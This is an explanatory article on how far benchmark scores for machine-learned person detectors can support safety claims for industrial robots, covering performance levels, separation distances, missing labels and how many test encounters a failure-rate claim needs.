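# Validating machine-learned perception in robots against benchmark datasets: what the evidence can and cannot establish

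## How robots detect people, and how a test score becomes a safety claim

A person detector is a machine-learned component that uses data from a camera or other sensor to report whether a person is present, and often where. Developers of industrial arms and of mobile robots such as warehouse vehicles use these detectors, or want to, to decide when a machine must slow down or stop. They test the detectors on benchmarks, each of which is a fixed set of recordings in which people have marked the right answers, with a fixed rule for scoring the detector's output. The score then often serves as evidence that the robot is safe to work beside. The strength of that evidence depends on how rarely the robot is allowed to fail, and on what else must go right, beyond detecting people in labelled recordings, for the machine to stop in time.

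### An arm that stops for people and works on for carts

*Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* (Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues, 2026) describes a production hall where a fixed robot arm shares its space with trained workers and driverless carts. The workers walk about freely and may carry tool boxes, while the carts transport goods. The arm must stop when a person comes near but should keep working when a cart passes, because the developers do not regard a collision between the arm and a cart as a safety hazard. In the laboratory version, three ceiling cameras cover the area from different angles, and a person detector has to tell workers from carts.

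Factories usually protect people from robots by simpler means. A fence keeps people out, and a switch on its door shuts off the robot's drives when somebody opens the door. A light curtain sends parallel beams across an opening and stops the robot when anything interrupts one of them. A laser scanner sweeps a beam across the floor, measures the distance to whatever reflects it, and slows or stops the robot when something is inside a zone the installer has defined. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026), a feasibility study, describes a typical arrangement in which a conveyor encloses part of the work area, a light curtain covers the open side, and a fail-safe controller issues the stop.

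All of this equipment works without a definition of a person. It detects only whether a beam reaches its receiver, so in the hall with the carts, a cart triggers it just as a worker does. Engineers can partly solve this problem by muting, which means switching a safeguard off while material passes. IFA (2017), the occupational-safety institute of the German Social Accident Insurance, lists muting among the common safety functions for machines. Muting suits a gap in a fence through which pallets arrive on a conveyor. But where people and carts cross the same open floor at any time, muting for a cart would also remove the protection of a worker walking beside it.

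The alternative, called speed and separation monitoring, is to let the robot and people move at the same time and keep a safe distance between them. Wagner (2017), in *Implications of robot motion planning on testing and validation*, distinguished a cautious version, which divides the floor into zones, from an ambitious one. The ambitious version would measure the position, speed and posture of everyone present and keep the robot no farther away than necessary. This lets the robot do the most work, but it needs software that can recognise people, hands and postures, and nobody knows how to write such software without machine learning.

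A current factory trial lies somewhere between the two. Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, put a two-armed robot on an electric-motor production line in South Korea without a fence. A neural network uses the three-dimensional point cloud from a laser sensor to estimate which parts of the space are occupied. The robot slows down if an outside object enters an outer zone and stops if one enters an inner zone. Because it reacts to any obstacle, the system doesn't have to determine what counts as a person, but it would also stop the robot for a passing cart.

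The robot ran for 5 hours and 10 minutes and produced 108 motors, slowing or pausing when workers came to load and unload. Kim and colleagues report a success rate of 99.4%, which is the share of cable insertions and solder joints that were good (322 of 324), not a measure of safety. The monitor had to react to people far less often. The operator was needed about every 12 to 15 minutes, or about 20 to 26 times in the whole run, and all of those visits could go well even if the monitor failed once in a hundred visits.

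### Safety functions and performance levels

Stopping the arm when a person approaches is a safety function, meaning that its failure can immediately increase the risk of injury. ISO 13849-1, *Safety of machinery* (2023), now in its fourth edition, is the international standard for the parts of a machine's control system that carry out such functions. Under this standard, a safety function involves a chain of equipment in which a sensor detects something, a logic unit processes the signal, and an actuator, such as a contactor or a valve, stops the dangerous movement. In the production hall, the cameras and the detector form the first part of this chain, and the arm's controller and switching gear form the rest.

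Designers must specify what each safety function has to do before they build it. According to DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), an overview by the German Social Accident Insurance, the specification must include the event that triggers the function, the required reaction, the time allowed for it and how often the function will be needed. The triggering event for a fence door is a switch changing state, whereas for the arm it is "a person comes near", and the difficulty with learned detectors begins with that wording.

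A safety function can fail safely or dangerously. If it stops the robot arm for no reason, production suffers but nobody gets hurt. Guidance from BSI (2023), the British standards body, defines a dangerous failure as one that prevents the safety function from operating when needed, or makes it less likely to operate. ISO 13849-1 expresses the reliability of a safety function as the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour. Older texts call this a probability per hour, but DGUV notes that the change of name had no technical consequences. The standard divides the range of permitted frequencies into five performance levels (PL), from a, the least demanding, to e, the most demanding. The bands below come from IFA, and the right-hand column is calculated from them.

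| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time per dangerous failure |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 hours |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 to 333,000 hours |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to below 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 333,000 to 1 million hours |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | 1 million to 10 million hours |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | 10 million to 100 million hours |

A year has 8,760 hours, so even the weakest system that still reaches PL d would fail dangerously about once in 114 years of continuous operation. This figure covers the whole chain of sensor, logic and drives. IFA adds their failure frequencies, so an excellent controller cannot make up for a poor sensor.

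The level a machine needs depends on the risk. The standard offers a decision tree with three questions: whether the injury would normally heal, how often or how long people are exposed, and whether they could get out of the way. In IFA's example, a paper-cutting guillotine needs PL e because the knife can amputate, the operator's hands are in the danger zone in every cycle, and the blade drops too fast for anyone to pull their hands away. Kurzidem and colleagues set PL b for the arm in the production hall, which means fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour. *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype for human-robot work that is meant to reach PL d, whose upper limit on the failure rate is ten times stricter.

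### Random and systematic failure

Measuring these very small numbers directly could take a century, so engineers calculate them from the known lifetimes of relays, valves and circuits, the layout of the system (one channel or two), and the share of faults that its self-tests catch. The calculation covers random hardware failures. Nobody can predict when a particular component will fail, but across thousands of similar components the failure rate is stable enough to estimate. A second channel helps a great deal because two components seldom fail together by chance.

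Systematic failures, by contrast, come from mistakes in the specification, design, software, manufacture or documentation, and they recur whenever the conditions that expose the mistake recur. In IFA's account, only a change to the design, manufacturing process, operating methods or documentation removes them, and a favourable failure calculation is meaningless if the designer has overlooked something fundamental. Duplicating components may not help either. In IFA's example, one overvoltage in the power supply can disable both of the ordinary controllers in a two-channel system. ISO 13849-1 requires measures to avoid and control systematic failures, such as reviews, tests, protection against environmental influences and a disciplined way of writing software, but it contains no formula for them comparable to the one for hardware. A safety function reaches its performance level only if its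 design meets both these requirements and those for hardware failures.

A person detector can suffer from either. If a camera's electronics die, that is a random hardware failure, and a self-test may well catch it. Suppose instead that a worker crouches to tie a shoe and the detector reports nobody. Every component is working exactly as its maker built it. The same picture will produce the same miss tomorrow, and a second copy of the detector, fed with that picture, will miss the worker too. Kurzidem and colleagues found this weakness in their own tests, and they group such cases under the term functional insufficiencies, which this text calls systematic weaknesses. (They also recognise random errors in machine learning, but by these they mean errors that stem from noise in the data, which is not the same thing as a worn-out relay.)

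Huang and colleagues describe the general difficulty as a clash between perception that is inherently probabilistic and industrial standards that require deterministic behaviour. That is a fair description of the problem as seen from outside, but "probabilistic" can mislead, because a trained network with fixed parameters normally gives the same output for the same input. Chance lies mostly in which situations occur in the workplace, and these are not independent of one another. For example, a worker who kneels beside the arm to clear a jam may do so every afternoon. A miss rate is the number of misses divided by the number of cases in which a person was present. It looks like the failure rate of a relay, but it averages over situations that the detector handles reliably and situations that it gets wrong every time.

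A miss of this kind would count as a dangerous failure under BSI's definition, because the stop does not operate when somebody needs it. However, the standard's hardware calculation does not include such misses, and DGUV points out that the software chapter of the fourth edition has no specific requirements for software that uses artificial intelligence. Developers who want to quantify misses therefore turn to test data.

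### Data in place of a specification

A light curtain must detect an opaque rod of a given thickness anywhere in its protected field, and a tester can check this with such a rod. No one-sentence specification like this exists for a person detector. Wagner asked, "What, exactly, tells us if a person is in an image?" A person may be standing or bent double, in overalls or a fire-protection suit, in full view or behind a crate with one arm showing. Any rule an engineer might write would miss some people or mistake an object such as a coat for a person.

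Machine learning gets around this by using examples. Developers collect pictures, and annotators draw a box around each person in them. The detector is a neural network with very many adjustable parameters. During training, a program shows it a picture, compares its boxes with the annotators' boxes, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the difference. The program repeats this many times over the whole collection. The finished detector gives each box a confidence value, and the system discards boxes that fall below a threshold chosen by the developers. A lower threshold means fewer missed people but more false alarms, so the arm in the production hall would stop more often for carts.

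The developers test the detector on labelled pictures that they kept out of training. They match its boxes to the annotators' boxes and count the people it found, the people it missed and the objects it wrongly reported as people. They compute a score from these counts.

No step in this procedure defines what a person is. Wagner compares the network with an older kind of recognition model, which was something like a stick figure with statistics for body shape and the arrangement of limbs. An engineer could inspect such a model and attach requirements to its parts. A deep network forms its own features from the examples, so a goal such as preventing pinched hands cannot be broken down into requirements on parts of the network. Kurzidem and colleagues call this paradoxical because machine learning is most useful where a full specification is impossible, yet the lack of a specification makes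 the result hard to verify. They answer that the training data represent the specification, and Wagner likewise treats the data as one form of requirements.

If that is right, a detector's test measures agreement with the annotators on the pictures the developers happened to collect, whereas an ordinary program that fails a test has violated a written requirement. If nobody in the collection wears a fire-protection suit, no requirement covers such suits, and the detector can score perfectly while missing everyone who wears one. To prevent such gaps, Kurzidem and colleagues first write down the operating conditions, the limits within which the system is meant to work, and then collect data for each entry. One entry sets a person's maximum walking speed at 1.6 metres per second, and others cover lighting, dust, the background and the objects that people carry. The list helps, but it can be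 incomplete, and the developers expect to extend it as they discover other conditions that matter.

### The argument from score to safety

Suppose a detector finds 98 of every 100 labelled people in a benchmark, and a manufacturer cites this to support the claim that the arm is safe. The argument from the score to the claim is usually unwritten, and it has six premises.

1. The score counts the misses that matter. A person beside the moving arm and a person at the far wall may weigh the same in the score, but only one of them is in danger.
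2. There are enough independent cases. A thousand consecutive frames of one worker crossing the hall amount to a single encounter, meaning one continuous period in which a person is where the robot must react to them.
3. The developer knows what the test data represent: which people and places they show, how the collectors chose them and how the annotators labelled them.
4. The workplace matches the test data in its lighting, camera height, clothing, clutter and whatever else affects the detector.
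5. The test data cover rare human-presence events, the uncommon ways for a person to be present, such as lying on the floor or standing behind a load.
6. The rest of the robot turns a detection into a timely stop. A person who walks at 1.6 metres per second covers 80 centimetres in half a second, and that distance has to be available.

A manufacturer rarely needs all six at once, because people make claims of very different strength on the basis of a score. Four of them are worth keeping apart:

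- Detector A beats detector B on this dataset.
- The miss rate on data of this kind is about x.
- The miss rate in this workplace is about x.
- The robot has fewer than y dangerous failures per hour.

Benchmarks are good for comparing two detectors. Both are tested on the same images with the same scoring rule, so many flaws in the test affect them equally, and the developer mainly has to show that the difference in scores is larger than chance would explain. But if the score combines misses that endanger people with harmless ones, the detector with the better score may not be better at avoiding the dangerous misses.

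A miss rate for a certain kind of data requires enough independent cases to make the rate stable, a description of the data so that readers know what the rate covers, and a unit, such as the frame or the encounter. The unit matters because a camera may deliver many frames a second, and a detector that misses a worker in one frame may find the same worker in the next. If the miss rate is 2% per frame, the rate per encounter can therefore be much lower. It can also be nearly 2%, if the misses all fall on the same few workers and last as long as those workers are there. The frame count alone is not enough to distinguish these cases.

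Extending the claim to this workplace also depends on how well the hall matches the dataset, and on rare events. The benchmark cannot establish either, because both concern the world outside it. Someone has to inspect the hall or collect data there.

A miss rate can't be compared directly with a limit on dangerous failures per hour, because it doesn't measure failures over time. To get from one to the other, a developer must know how often people come near the robot, and multiply the number of encounters per hour by the share in which the robot fails to stop in time. With four encounters an hour, about the operator's rate on Kim and colleagues' motor line, staying within PL d would allow at most one failed encounter in four million, even if the hardware never broke. The detector need not achieve this alone, because another sensor may catch a person it misses, or the arm may move slowly enough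 to do no harm. Even a perfect detector would not guarantee the result, because a brake can fail or a stop can come too late.

If a manufacturer collects evidence for each premise from separate sources, the combined argument can fail even when every piece is sound, as Reynolds (2026) argues in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*. The paper deals with language models in professional work, but the reasoning is general. An inference from one study supports the next step only if that step starts from what the study measured, with the same system, population, conditions, outcome and period. Studies often seem to connect because they use the same term, but the term can refer to different things in each. Reynolds's examples include "legal reasoning" and "human oversight".

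"Person detection" also means different things in different settings. In a benchmark, it may mean that the detector's box overlaps an annotator's box in a single picture. In a production hall, it means that the controller receives a stop signal while the worker is still out of the robot arm's reach. A detector's developer might measure a low miss rate per frame, while the company installing the arm measures how long the arm takes to stop after a signal. Both results may be correct, but if the software waits until it has detected a person in several frames before sending the signal, neither measurement includes that delay, during which the worker continues to walk.

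## What a detection score measures

A program scores a person detector one picture at a time. It uses no information about the robot, so the score is the same whether the robot's arm is at rest or swinging towards somebody.

### Boxes, matches and averages

Scoring a detector requires a rule for when its box and an annotator's box refer to the same person. The usual rule uses intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the annotator's box is 100 pixels wide and 200 high, and the detector's box is the same size but 20 pixels to the right. They share 16,000 pixels and together cover 24,000, so the IoU is 0.67. A common threshold for a match is 0.5. A box around only the upper half of the person has an IoU of exactly 0.5 and can still pass. But some software estimates where a person stands from the lower edge of the box,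 and with a camera on the robot, such a box would place the person farther away than they are.

The program computes two rates from the matches. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that match a labelled person. Recall is the share of labelled people that the detector finds, so the miss rate is one minus recall. *Risk Ranked Recall*, a 2021 paper on metrics for autonomous vehicles, gives the example of a picture with four vehicles. A detector that finds any two of them has a recall of 50%.

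Both rates depend on the confidence threshold. Average precision (AP) removes this dependence by ranking the boxes from most to least confident and averaging precision over the levels of recall. In the following example, a test contains four labelled people and the detector produces five boxes.

| Confidence | Matches a person? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 1/1 = 1.00 | 0.25 |
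| 0.90 | yes | 2/2 = 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | no | 2/3 = 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | yes | 3/4 = 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.40 | no | 3/5 = 0.60 | 0.75 |

Each person the detector finds adds a quarter of the precision at that point, and the one it never finds adds nothing. The result is 0.25 × (1.00 + 1.00 + 0.75 + 0) = 0.69.

Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of this figure over all object classes, and often over several IoU thresholds. COCO, a widely used collection of everyday photographs, has 80 classes. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original labels of COCO's validation images include 11,004 people and nine toasters, yet each of these classes contributes one eightieth of the mean. A developer can look up the AP for people alone, but that figure covers all confidence thresholds, and the robot will run at only one. The miss rate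 at that threshold is more useful for a safety argument.

### Equal scores, unequal danger

Suppose a test contains 100 labelled people, 20 of them so close that the robot must react.

| Detector | Found among the 20 near people | Found among the 80 others | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 70 | 90% |
| B | 10 | 80 | 90% |

A and B have the same average precision if their hits and false alarms also come in the same order when ranked by confidence. Yet B misses half the people in danger, while A misses none. A detector can find distant people and miss near ones because a person close to the camera may be partly outside the picture or half hidden behind the arm.

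What counts as near depends on how fast the robot and the person move and how long the robot takes to stop. ISO/TS 15066, the technical specification on collaborative robots, gives a formula for the protective separation distance, the smallest distance at which the robot can still stop before it reaches the person. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the second edition of ISO 10218-2, incorporates most of that specification. Its clause 5.14.5 covers speed and separation monitoring, and the separation distance is in Annex L, which is normative, meaning that it is part of the requirements. The formula in ISO/TS 15066 is a sum:

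Sp = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

In the example below, an arm moves towards a worker at 1.0 m/s, takes 0.3 seconds to react and then takes 0.4 seconds to brake. The example uses a simplified version of the formula in *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance*. This version assumes that the arm brakes evenly, so while braking it covers half the distance it would have covered at full speed.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
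|---|---|---|
| Sh | How far the person walks until the robot has stopped | 1.6 m/s × 0.7 s = 1.12 m |
| Sr | How far the robot moves before it begins to brake | 1.0 m/s × 0.3 s = 0.30 m |
| Ss | How far the robot moves while braking | 1.0 m/s × 0.4 s ÷ 2 = 0.20 m |
| C | How far a body part can enter the monitored area before the sensor registers it | 0 m |
| Zd | Error in the person's measured position | 0.15 m |
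| Zr | Error in the robot's position | 0.01 m |
| Sp | Protective separation distance | 1.78 m |

The last three inputs are close to values in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* (2025), in which Bricher and Müller tested four learned methods of locating people with a colour and depth camera. They omitted C because the standards neglect it when the resolution is finer than 14 millimetres, as their camera's was.

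A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 0.16 metres during each additional 0.1 seconds of detection delay. In this example the arm moves another 0.10 metres in that time, so an extra 0.1 seconds increases the required separation distance to 2.04 metres. Benchmark scores don't include this delay. To measure it, Bricher and Müller had the robot controller flash a light bulb in view of the camera and timed how long the robot took to slow down. The delay was longest when the bulb lit up just after the camera had taken a picture, because most of the processing then had to run twice. Depending on the method, the delay increased the separation distance by up to almost 1.4 metres, which at 1.6 m/s corresponds to nearly 0.9 seconds.

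A score based on boxes in a picture also leaves out the position error Zd. In Bricher and Müller's tests, the whole-body methods measured depth to within 10 centimetres at less than 4 metres from the camera, but beyond 5 metres the errors could exceed half a metre. The method that separated individual body parts had a high delay but located them well, and the robot finished its task soonest on average when it used this method.

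### Frames and encounters

The formula has no term for a person whom the detector misses. But if the detector finds the person a little later, the miss has only delayed the reaction, and a developer can convert the delay into metres. At ten frames a second, each consecutive missed frame adds 0.1 seconds, in which the worker walks 0.16 metres.

Suppose a detector misses 100 of the 5,000 frames in 100 encounters of 50 frames each, or 2%, and the installer has left half a metre beyond the protective separation distance. If every encounter contains one missed frame, each worker gets an extra 0.16 metres closer before the robot stops (counting only the worker's movement), and the margin covers it. If the detector misses two workers in all 50 frames, two encounters fail. If it misses 20 workers for the first five frames each, just as they reach the point where the robot must react, each gets an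 extra 0.8 metres closer and 20 encounters fail. The same 2% per frame can therefore mean that 0%, 2% or 20% of encounters fail. To tell these cases apart, a developer has to record how long each run of misses lasts and where the person was at the time.

### Scoring the stop decision

A test can account for the robot by scoring the stop decisions that a vision system would cause. Taiwo and Ekechi (2026), in *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking*, did this for a single ordinary colour camera, which can't measure depth directly. They used public video of 898 pedestrians in three outdoor scenes (ETH, Hotel and Zara01). Fixed cameras filmed the scenes from above, and annotators marked each person's position on the ground every 0.4 seconds.

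These recordings contain no robots, so Taiwo and Ekechi simulated them as stationary discs with a radius of 0.30 metres, placed at the points of a one-metre grid over the area where people walked. Each combination of a pedestrian, a robot and a frame is one sample. A sample is unsafe if the gap between the pedestrian and the disc is below a threshold, for instance 0.5 metres. The system misses a danger if it lets the robot proceed in an unsafe sample.

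The study grew out of an earlier laboratory test with one participant. The same researchers had reported 0.0% missed-danger frames and 65.0% unnecessary-stop frames in that test, but could not tell whether the camera or the stopping rule was responsible. The rule used only the person's sideways distance from the robot, as seen from the camera, and ignored depth. The sideways distance is one leg of a right-angled triangle whose hypotenuse is the true distance, so it can never be the greater of the two. Given accurate positions, the sideways rule therefore stops the robot whenever a rule based on the true distance would, and can't miss a danger.

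Taiwo and Ekechi confirmed this by giving the sideways rule the annotators' positions instead of the camera's estimates. The rule missed none of 73,026 unsafe events across the three scenes and four thresholds. However, only 5.6% to 31.9% of its stops were justified, and the simulated robots stood still for 22% to 52% of the time with nobody within the threshold. One would therefore expect the rule alone to produce the laboratory's miss rate of zero, as long as the sideways positions are accurate.

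They then ran the full system with a standard detector that they had not retrained for these views. The detector found 43% of the annotated pedestrians in Zara01 and 26% in Hotel. In a brief trial on ETH, where the camera points almost straight down, it found 9%, so they left that scene out. The most accurate of three methods for placing each detected person on the ground used the known geometry of the scene. Its root-mean-square error was 0.59 metres in Zara01 and 0.51 metres in Hotel. The table shows the results with this method and a threshold of 0.5 metres. An event is an unbroken run of unsafe samples for one pedestrian and one robot. The percentages of missed events are calculated from the published counts.

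| Scene | Stopping rule | Unsafe samples missed | Unsafe events missed | Stops that were justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zara01 | True distance | 56.7% | 806 of 1,778 (45%) | 64.5% |
| Zara01 | Sideways distance | 38.8% | 503 of 1,778 (28%) | 17.4% |
| Zara01 | True distance with safety margin | 37.9% | 508 of 1,778 (29%) | 27.3% |
| Hotel | True distance | 77.5% | 1,764 of 2,470 (71%) | 63.8% |
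| Hotel | Sideways distance | 70.6% | 1,530 of 2,470 (62%) | 16.8% |
| Hotel | True distance with safety margin | 65.2% | 1,337 of 2,470 (54%) | 19.6% |

The safety margin makes the robot stop earlier when the position estimate is less certain. With the margin, the robot missed about as many dangers in Zara01 as it did with the sideways rule, and a larger share of its stops were justified. But with the least accurate method of placing people, the margin multiplied the rate of unnecessary stops by 2.4 to 3.3.

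Fewer events than samples go wrong, but counting by event is lenient, because a single stop counts as success even if it comes at the last moment of the event. The samples are also far apart. In the 0.4 seconds between them, a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 0.64 metres, which is more than the threshold.

Taiwo and Ekechi used Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing out a joint result, to estimate how much the rule and the camera each contributed to the missed dangers. They tested the true-distance rule and the sideways rule, each with true and with estimated positions. With true positions, neither rule misses any dangers. With estimated positions in Zara01, the true-distance rule misses 56.7% and the sideways rule 38.8%. The effect of changing the rule depends on whether the change comes before or after the switch to the camera's estimates, so the method averages both orders.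 Changing to the sideways rule adds 0 percentage points with true positions and −17.9 with estimated ones, an average of about −9. Switching to estimated positions adds 56.7 points under the true-distance rule and 38.8 under the sideways rule, an average of about 48. Before rounding, the two averages add up to the 38.8% that the deployed system misses. So perception caused all the missed dangers, and the sideways rule masked some of them by stopping the robot more often.

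Under the true-distance rule, 33.0 of the 56.7 points in Zara01 came from samples for which the system had no position estimate, and 23.7 came from wrong estimates. In Hotel, missing estimates accounted for 64.2 points and wrong estimates for 13.3. The position error of 0.59 metres doesn't reflect the missing estimates, because it covers only the people the system found. Missed people also slightly reduced the number of unnecessary stops, since a person the detector misses can't trigger one.

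If a robot stops for any pedestrian, it may stop for one person while the detector misses another who is closer, and a count per robot leaves out that miss. Counting per robot lowers the share of dangers that the sideways rule missed in Zara01 from 38.8% to 13.0%. Stopping for someone else helps in a crowd but not when one worker is alone with the machine.

Taiwo and Ekechi describe their results as offline classifications, not as evidence of collision avoidance. Their robots never moved, so braking played no part, and even their largest threshold, 1.00 metre, is well below the 1.78 metres in the example above. The pedestrians had no robot to react to. The cameras viewed people from above, not from a robot's position, and a detector trained for such views would probably miss fewer people, so the miss rates are weak evidence about other systems. The procedure is easier to apply elsewhere.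 A developer can run the stopping rule on true positions and then on estimated ones, and report missed events and missing estimates separately.

### Weighting people by danger

Research on automated driving has kept the ordinary benchmark but given some objects more weight than others. *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) proposes scoring how critical each object is, based on its distance, whether its path leads to a collision, and how soon the collision would happen. Missing a critical object then lowers the safety-weighted recall more than missing a harmless one. With a weight of 5 for each near person and 1 for everyone else, detector A gets 170 of 180 points (94%) and detector B gets 130 (72%), although their unweighted recall is equal.

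The choice of 5 is arbitrary. With a weight of 2, the scores would be 92% and 83%, and B would look much better. *Object criticality for safer navigation* (2024) describes the overall weight as a linear combination of the three factors, so someone also has to decide how much distance should count relative to time to collision. *Risk Ranked Recall* avoids some of this by reporting recall separately for each level of risk. B's recall would be 50% for near people and 100% for the others, with no weighting to obscure the difference.

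But even separate figures depend on which people count as at risk, and deciding that requires assumptions about what the machine will do next. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) predicts where each object will move and checks whether it will come within a safety distance of the vehicle. Other metrics use the vehicle's planner, the software that chooses its path, to determine which detection errors would change its behaviour. Suppose an arm is moving away from a worker who stands 80 centimetres behind it. A metric based on the arm's current path would treat a miss as harmless, even though the next step of the program may swing the arm back. A metric based on the whole program can account for this, but its score holds only for that program. Reprogramming the arm may make the score wrong even if the detector and the test data stay the same.

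Geometric metrics require less knowledge of the planner. *USC* (2022) checks whether the detector's three-dimensional box satisfies certain spatial constraints, because a box can overlap an obstacle well overall but leave part of the obstacle's near side uncovered. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) compares this metric with the collision rate in a driving simulation where the detector's errors affect the vehicle's behavior. Any safety-weighted metric needs such a check, because otherwise the weights only reflect their designers' opinion of what is dangerous. A check in simulated traffic isn't enough to validate the metric for a robot arm, though, because an arm moves and stops differently. For a fixed arm, it is simpler to report misses by distance and let the installer apply the separation distance for that machine.

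### People nobody labelled

All these scores, weighted or not, are calculated as if the labels were correct and complete. If the annotators overlooked a person in a picture and the detector overlooks that person too, the scoring program records no miss. If the detector finds the person, the program records a false alarm. An unlabelled person can therefore lower a detector's precision but never its recall.

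*From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees et al., 2025) measured how often pedestrians were left unlabelled in KITTI, a collection of street scenes filmed from a car. Several annotators marked every person they could find in 1,497 pictures, and further annotators voted on whether each box contained a pedestrian. The original labels had 896 pedestrians. The new labels, which covered every visible pedestrian, added 683. Many of these were tiny, doubtful, or in regions that the KITTI team had deliberately left unlabelled and marked "don't care". Excluding all of those left 42, each at least 40 pixels tall and recognisable to most annotators. The paper also reports an error rate of 18% to 49%, but this includes people who had a label in the wrong place.

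A year later, Penquitt and colleagues relabelled parts of four datasets. The changes for people were as follows.

| Dataset and class | Original labels | New labels | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, person | 11,004 | 16,667 | +51.5% |
| Pascal VOC, person | 5,110 | 5,813 | +13.8% |
| Cityscapes, person | 3,419 | 3,559 | +4.1% |
| KITTI, pedestrian | 3,591 | 5,912 | +64.6% |
| KITTI, person sitting | 182 | 801 | +340.1% |

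(The KITTI rows cover most of its images, and the other rows cover the validation sets.) These increases overstate the number of mistakes because the new labels cover each person separately, whereas COCO's annotators could mark a group as a single crowd region and KITTI has "don't care" regions. Across all classes in COCO, the number of missing labels fell from 16,219 to 2,685 when the researchers counted only objects at least 40 pixels tall on which annotators largely agreed. Small figures are often far from the camera, and a robot may not need to react to them. The increase in labels for seated people is more worrying for a workplace, where someone may well sit or crouch beside a machine.

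New labels can also change which detector ranks first. Penquitt and colleagues found that rankings stayed largely stable except on KITTI. There, RT-DETR-L, which was trained on KITTI's original labels, fell from 78.5 to 27.3 points of average precision, while Grounding DINO, a general-purpose detector, rose from 29.2 to 39.4 and moved from fourth place to first. Different treatment of "don't care" regions may explain part of this change. The researchers suspect that the trained detectors had adapted to the original data. If so, those detectors had learned to leave out the same objects as the annotators.

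Missing labels limit how low a miss rate a test can verify. Suppose 1,000 people appear in the pictures and 20 of them have no label. The detector misses 5 of the 980 labelled people, so its measured miss rate is about 0.5%. It may have found all or none of the other 20, so the true rate lies between 0.5% and 2.5%. In general, if a fraction u of the people have no label and the measured miss rate is m, the true rate lies between m(1 − u) and m(1 − u) + u. Even a perfect score only shows that the miss rate is no higher than u. For KITTI, counting only the 42 large and recognisable pedestrians without labels gives a u of about 4.5%. The true miss rate is probably nearer the top of the range than the middle, because people who are hard for annotators to see are often hard for detectors too.

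Better labels help, but they are expensive and still incomplete. Experts who checked samples of the relabelled datasets estimated that the new labels omitted between 3.8% and 11.6% of visible objects, compared with between 11.1% and 41.5% for the original labels. Software that searches for missing labels is cheaper, but it relies on detectors to suggest where a person might be. In the 2025 study, Penquitt and colleagues found that such methods overlooked up to 66% of the errors, mainly because the detectors never proposed a box there. These methods are therefore least likely to find the people whom detectors miss, who matter most for the test.

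A developer who stages a test relies less on annotators. If a worker crosses the hall at an agreed time, the developer knows a person was present even if nobody can make them out in the picture. Bricher and Müller fitted a test subject with markers and tracked the markers with a separate motion-capture system, so they knew where the person was even when the detector failed. In certain poses, one of their methods could not find the person at all. They had only one subject, so the result doesn't show how common such failures are, but it doesn't depend on correctly labelled pictures.

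## How many test cases a failure rate needs

Suppose a developer stages 300 encounters in which a worker walks up to the robot, and the detector finds the worker every time. The true miss rate could still be above zero, because a detector that misses one person in a thousand would pass the same test without a miss about three times in four. The developer can only work out which miss rates the clean result makes implausible.

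### The rule of three

If a detector misses each person with probability p, and the encounters are independent of one another, it gets through n encounters without a miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The developer looks for the value of p at which such a clean run would have a chance of only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 encounters without a miss, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%.

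As Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, 95% confidence means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. The probability that the rate is below the bound also depends on what the developer had reason to believe before the test, so it isn't necessarily 95%.

Each miss raises the bound. The 3 becomes 4.7 with one miss and 6.3 with two, so a developer who sees one miss needs about 470 encounters to claim the same 1%.

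### From encounters to hours

A performance level limits dangerous failures per hour, so the developer has to convert. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, give the calculation for any program that receives K inputs per hour and fails on each with probability p. The probability of at least one failure in t hours is

1 − (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ 1 − e^(−Kpt)

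which corresponds to a failure rate of K × p per hour. The calculation assumes that p stays constant. If it varied over time, Butler and Finelli note, the testing would take even longer.

For a person detector, the inputs are encounters. This example assumes that there are 60 an hour and that every miss is dangerous. To stay below 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, the upper limit of PL d, the detector must miss fewer than one encounter in 60 million. By the rule of three, showing this takes 180 million encounters without a miss. The same calculation for the other levels gives the following.

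| Performance level | Upper limit per hour | Encounters without a miss | Hours of operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁴ | 1.8 million | 30,000 (3.4 years) |
| b | 10⁻⁵ | 18 million | 300,000 (34 years) |
| c | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 60 million | 1 million (114 years) |
| d | 10⁻⁶ | 180 million | 3 million (342 years) |
| e | 10⁻⁷ | 1.8 billion | 30 million (3,425 years) |

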